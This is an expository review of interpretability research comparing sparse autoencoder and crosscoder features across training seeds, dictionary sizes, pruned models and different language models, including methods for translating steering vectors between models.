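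The two dictionaries in each pair describe the same model, so an unmatched entry cannot be a feature that one model has and another lacks. Yet some unmatched entries are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and an automatic description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to small groups of characters inside longer words.

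The share of entries without a counterpart fell only slowly as more dictionaries were added. With nine dictionaries, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of a dictionary's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

#### ReLU and TopK

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders agreed more across seeds than TopK autoencoders, even at the same sparsity. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured the difference on GPT-2's residual stream, using dictionaries of 16,384 entries. They counted an entry as present in another dictionary if its decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with at least one decoder direction there. This rule is more lenient than the one above because it ignores the encoder. Stable entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable ones in at most 5%.

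| Autoencoder | Active entries | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always predicts the average. At a similar number of active entries, ReLU dictionaries are more stable than TopK dictionaries but less accurate. Lower accuracy does not fully explain their stability, because the ReLU dictionary with 91 active entries is about as accurate as the TopK dictionary with 32 and has a larger share of stable entries.

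### What the unstable entries represent

The unstable entries matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable entries from the reconstruction damaged its accuracy and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing unstable ones. They removed four times as many unstable entries because these are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Automatic descriptions of unstable entries also tended to be more superficial, with 38.9% mentioning a substring, compared with 11.3% for stable entries.

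Many entries may be unstable because different runs divide the same information differently. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had general directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but an entry from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The dictionaries represented the same plane using different directions, much as networks A and B divide red and blue differently.

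In GPT-2, the unstable entries from different runs covered similar subspaces. But the effective dimension of these subspaces was about 60% of the residual stream's, and two random subspaces of that size would capture about 60% of each other, so part of the similarity is expected by chance. The artificial data show that a shared subspace can produce unstable entries, but not that it explains all of them in real models.

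Longer training does not remove the instability, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few entries were stable, although automatic descriptions could still score highly. An entry that is easy to describe therefore might not appear in another run.

### Dictionary size

Agreement between seeds depends strongly on the size of the dictionary. Peng and colleagues trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns text into vectors, and paired entries whose decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7:

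| Entries | Active per input | Matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The number of matches grows 38-fold while the share falls. Dravid and colleagues found the same pattern for units in larger models. Both dictionary size and the number of active entries per input could contribute to the fall, since the largest dictionaries have twice as many active entries. Paulo and Belrose found that increasing this number also lowers agreement.

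Peng and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common features first, so two dictionaries would agree on common features and differ on rare ones. In support of this, 72.6% of the entries in a 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Dictionaries of 16,384 entries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components, the directions of greatest variance, shared at most 15%.

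Paulo and Belrose instead regard a dictionary as a useful way to divide up activations, and doubt that it lists the features a model really uses. The disagreement is mostly about rare features. Peng and colleagues expect larger dictionaries with suitable sparsity to recover more of them, but their proof guarantees recovery only for features that are common enough. The results so far support a shared core of features but give much less reason to trust any particular rare entry.

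#### Penalising the weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on squared weights to TopK autoencoders for Pythia-70M. Among entries still in use after training, the share that passed the stricter matching rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

The penalty also disabled about 90% of the dictionary. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 entries remained active. About 35% of these were shared, or roughly 600 entries, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty, so the number of shared entries grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size. Training an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,700 entries would test this, but they leave that to future work.

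### Controlling for the dictionary's seed

A comparison between networks needs a baseline, which is how well two dictionaries trained on the same network match. Suppose 40% of the entries match between a dictionary for network A and one for network B. If only 40% also match between two dictionaries for A, the comparison gives no evidence that A and B have different features. If 90% match between the two dictionaries for A, much of the disagreement between A and B probably comes from differences between the networks. The baseline should use the same dictionary size, sparsity, training data and matching rule as the comparison between networks, and each dictionary should have its own seed.

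*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares language models before and after pruning, and shows what can happen when dictionaries share a seed. Two dictionaries for the same model, trained from different seeds, matched on only 1.1–3.9% of entries, while dictionaries for the original and lightly pruned models matched on 50–80%. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference in the pruning comparisons, and take the large gap as confirmation that they measured real effects of pruning.

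A more likely explanation is that the matching dictionaries started from the same weights. Pruning cannot make a model's features more similar to the original features than those features are to themselves. A shared start would also explain the study's most surprising result, that rare entries survive pruning best. In Gemma 3 1B, one type of pruning at 30% preserved 76.0% of the rarest fifth of entries but only 14.6% of the most common fifth. Rare entries receive fewer updates, so they may stay closer to their shared initial directions. Both Peng and colleagues and Paulo and Belrose found broadly the opposite across different seeds, where common entries were more likely to have matches.

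Applying the same dictionary to both models avoids this problem if the models still use the same coordinates. Borobia and colleagues did this with a published dictionary for Gemma 3. It left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model and only 2.4% after Wanda, an activation-aware pruning method, had removed half the weights. But pruning had raised perplexity from 64 to about 34,000, so the model could barely predict text. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a model's features still function as before.

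### Putting two networks in a common frame

Networks that start from different weights may have residual streams that differ by an arbitrary rotation, so comparing their decoder directions is not enough. If the streams have different widths, the cosine between a direction in one network and a direction in the other is undefined. Researchers can compare when the dictionary entries are active, rotate one network's activations into the other's coordinates, or train a single dictionary on both networks.

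#### Correlating entry activations

A dictionary entry's activations do not depend on the layer's coordinates, so researchers can run two models on the same text and correlate the entries' activations, as they would with units. Peng and colleagues did this for Gemini Embedding 2 and an embedding model based on Llama, with 131,072 entries for each. About 11,000 pairs (8% of the dictionary) had a correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) had one of at least 0.5. The matches included entries for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and milkvetch plants.

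Those percentages have no direct baseline, because the seed comparison stopped at 32,768 entries and compared directions instead of activations. Agreement between dictionaries for one model might also be low at 131,072 entries. Like unit matching, the method handles divided features and rare inputs poorly.

#### Fitting a rotation first

McCann fitted a rotation between the residual streams of Pythia-70M models trained from different random seeds, then applied one model's dictionary to another's activations. Without the rotation, explained variance was below zero from the third layer onward, which is worse than always predicting the average. With the rotation, it was 0.85–0.99. McCann concludes that the dictionaries are universal up to rotation.

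The failure without a rotation is good evidence that the models use different coordinates, but the success after rotation is weaker evidence that they share features. In a much smaller transformer trained on sequences of brackets, McCann's dictionary reconstructed rotated activations with an explained variance of 0.976–0.990, but it also achieved 0.94–0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The fitted rotation tends to align the models' covariances, which could account for most of the recovery.

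Comparing when entries are active is a more direct test. In the Pythia models, rotation raised the average correlation between an entry's activations in the two models from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44, depending on the layer. Only 15–51% of entries had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation therefore recovers some of the correspondence, but far less than one would expect from the reconstruction scores.

McCann's decoder cosines are harder to explain. At intermediate layers, at least 99% of entries had a counterpart in another model's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91–0.93. This was before any rotation. If the streams differ by a random rotation, the directions should be almost unrelated. Cosines between unrelated directions in 512 dimensions have a standard deviation of

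$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{512}} \approx 0.044,$$

so the best match among 4,096 entries, the size of McCann's smaller dictionaries, should be about 0.16. Even dictionaries for a single Pythia-70M model can agree much less than McCann's. Without a weight penalty, Jedryszek and Crook found average best cosines of at most 0.32 between seeds, though their dictionaries were of a different type and size.

The most likely explanation is that McCann's dictionaries all started from the same weights and stayed close to them. McCann trained and evaluated the Pythia dictionaries on activations from only about 65,000 tokens, while Paulo and Belrose trained theirs on 8 billion. Even if the decoder barely changed, an encoder could learn to reconstruct 512-dimensional activations fairly well by combining the decoder's 4,096 directions. McCann attributes the mismatch to encoders that read from rotated coordinates,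 but a decoder must also write in its own model's coordinates, so a feature's decoder direction should rotate too.

McCann does not state whether the dictionaries shared starting weights. Retraining them with separate seeds would test this explanation. The random rotation finding does not depend on whether they did, because McCann fitted the rotation to the models' activations, not to their dictionaries.

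Comparing models of different sizes requires a more general map than a rotation. McCann reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) learned affine maps, which combine a linear map with a constant shift, and used them to transfer dictionaries between language models. Starting a larger model's autoencoder from a small model's dictionary saved considerable computation.

#### Training one dictionary on several models

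A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs two models' activations from one set of entry activations $f_j$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}_A = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^A + \mathbf{b}_A, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}_B = \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^B + \mathbf{b}_B.$$

Each entry has a direction in model A and another in model B, so the models can have different coordinates and widths. To classify an entry, researchers compare the lengths of its directions:

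$$r_j = \frac{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^A\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^A\rVert+\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^B\rVert}.$$

A value near 1 suggests that the feature is unique to A, a value near 0 suggests that it is unique to B, and a value near 0.5 suggests that A and B share it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that an L1 penalty can make this test wrong. The penalty for each entry is proportional to

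$$f_j\big(\lVert\mathbf{d}_j^A\rVert + \lVert\mathbf{d}_j^B\rVert\big).$$

Suppose a feature has strength 1 in A and 0.1 in B, the entry's activation is 1, and the penalty weight is 0.2. The loss for B is then $(0.1-c)^2 + 0.2c$, where $c$ is the length of the entry's direction in B. This loss is lowest at $c=0$, so the feature appears unique to A in the crosscoder, although it is also present in B. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

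An L1 crosscoder can also split a shared feature into one entry for A and another for B, which is called latent decoupling. If both directions have length 1, the penalty is $1+1=2$ whether the feature has one shared entry or two separate ones, so the training objective does not favor the shared entry. Limiting the number of active entries discourages splitting, because the split version uses two of the allowed entries instead of one.

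Minder and colleagues tested both problems on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. For each entry that appeared unique to the chat model, they calculated how much of its chat direction best explained each model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x \lVert \beta f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

A ratio $\beta_j^{\text{base}}/\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ near 0 suggests a feature specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 means the feature is equally present in both models. The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 entries as unique to the chat model, but most showed signs of shrinkage or decoupling. A crosscoder with BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active entries in a batch, found more genuinely chat-specific entries. This ratio test uses the chat model's direction in the base model, so it works only when the two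 models share coordinates, as a model and its fine-tuned version usually do.

#### Features wrongly labelled as shared

Crosscoders can also miss real differences because each entry has to help reconstruct both models, which favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Even the 500 entries most biased towards Llama had an average $r_j$ of only 0.89, so each still had some connection to Qwen.

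They therefore reserved some entries for each model and fixed the other model's directions for those entries at zero. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this version recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but usually with more false positives. Some of these false positives were shared concepts placed in a reserved group. The design fixes which entries are reserved, so an entry's place in a reserved group is not evidence that the other model lacks the feature.

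To check the entries independently, Jiralerspong and Bricken mapped each entry's direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map. They added the original direction to one model's activations and the mapped direction to the other's, then asked a language model to judge whether the two models' behaviour changed in the same way. The reserved entries failed to transfer more often than the ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided entries. The reserved entries included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. A failed transfer is evidence that a feature exists in only one model, but it could also mean that the linear map was poor for that direction.

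The raw cosine between a feature's directions in two models cannot show whether the models share that feature. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a standard transformer with a mixture-of-experts model and reports many dictionary entries whose vectors have similar lengths in both models but nearly perpendicular directions. If the models started from different weights, we would expect this even for shared features, because the models' coordinates would not be aligned.

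*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the same idea to three vision models, using one dictionary for all of them. Concepts shared by more models tended to be more important, and the dictionary contained shared concepts that separate dictionaries had missed. Joint training may find features that a separate dictionary divides differently, but it also favors entries that serve every model.

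A simple control would be to train a crosscoder on a network and a rotated copy of it. The two have the same features, so any entry that appears unique to one would be a false positive. Retraining the crosscoder with a different seed would show which shared entries are reproducible.

#### Moving steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken used their crosscoder to translate such vectors from Llama to Qwen. They found the shared entries whose Llama directions were most similar to a vector, then averaged the corresponding Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. A vector that made Llama sycophantic had a very similar effect on Qwen after translation. The vector had a cosine similarity of at most 0.38 with any single entry, so the crosscoder had not simply learned it as one entry. This is better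 evidence of a common frame than reconstruction alone, because it tests how a direction affects the second model's behaviour.

McCann also tested steering vectors, but did not rotate them in the Pythia-scale tests. Vectors for sentiment, names and the size of numbers changed other models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the original model's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but KL divergence, the measure used, shows only how much predictions changed, not whether they changed in the intended direction. The experiment shows that unrotated vectors transfer badly, but not whether the fitted rotation would make them work.
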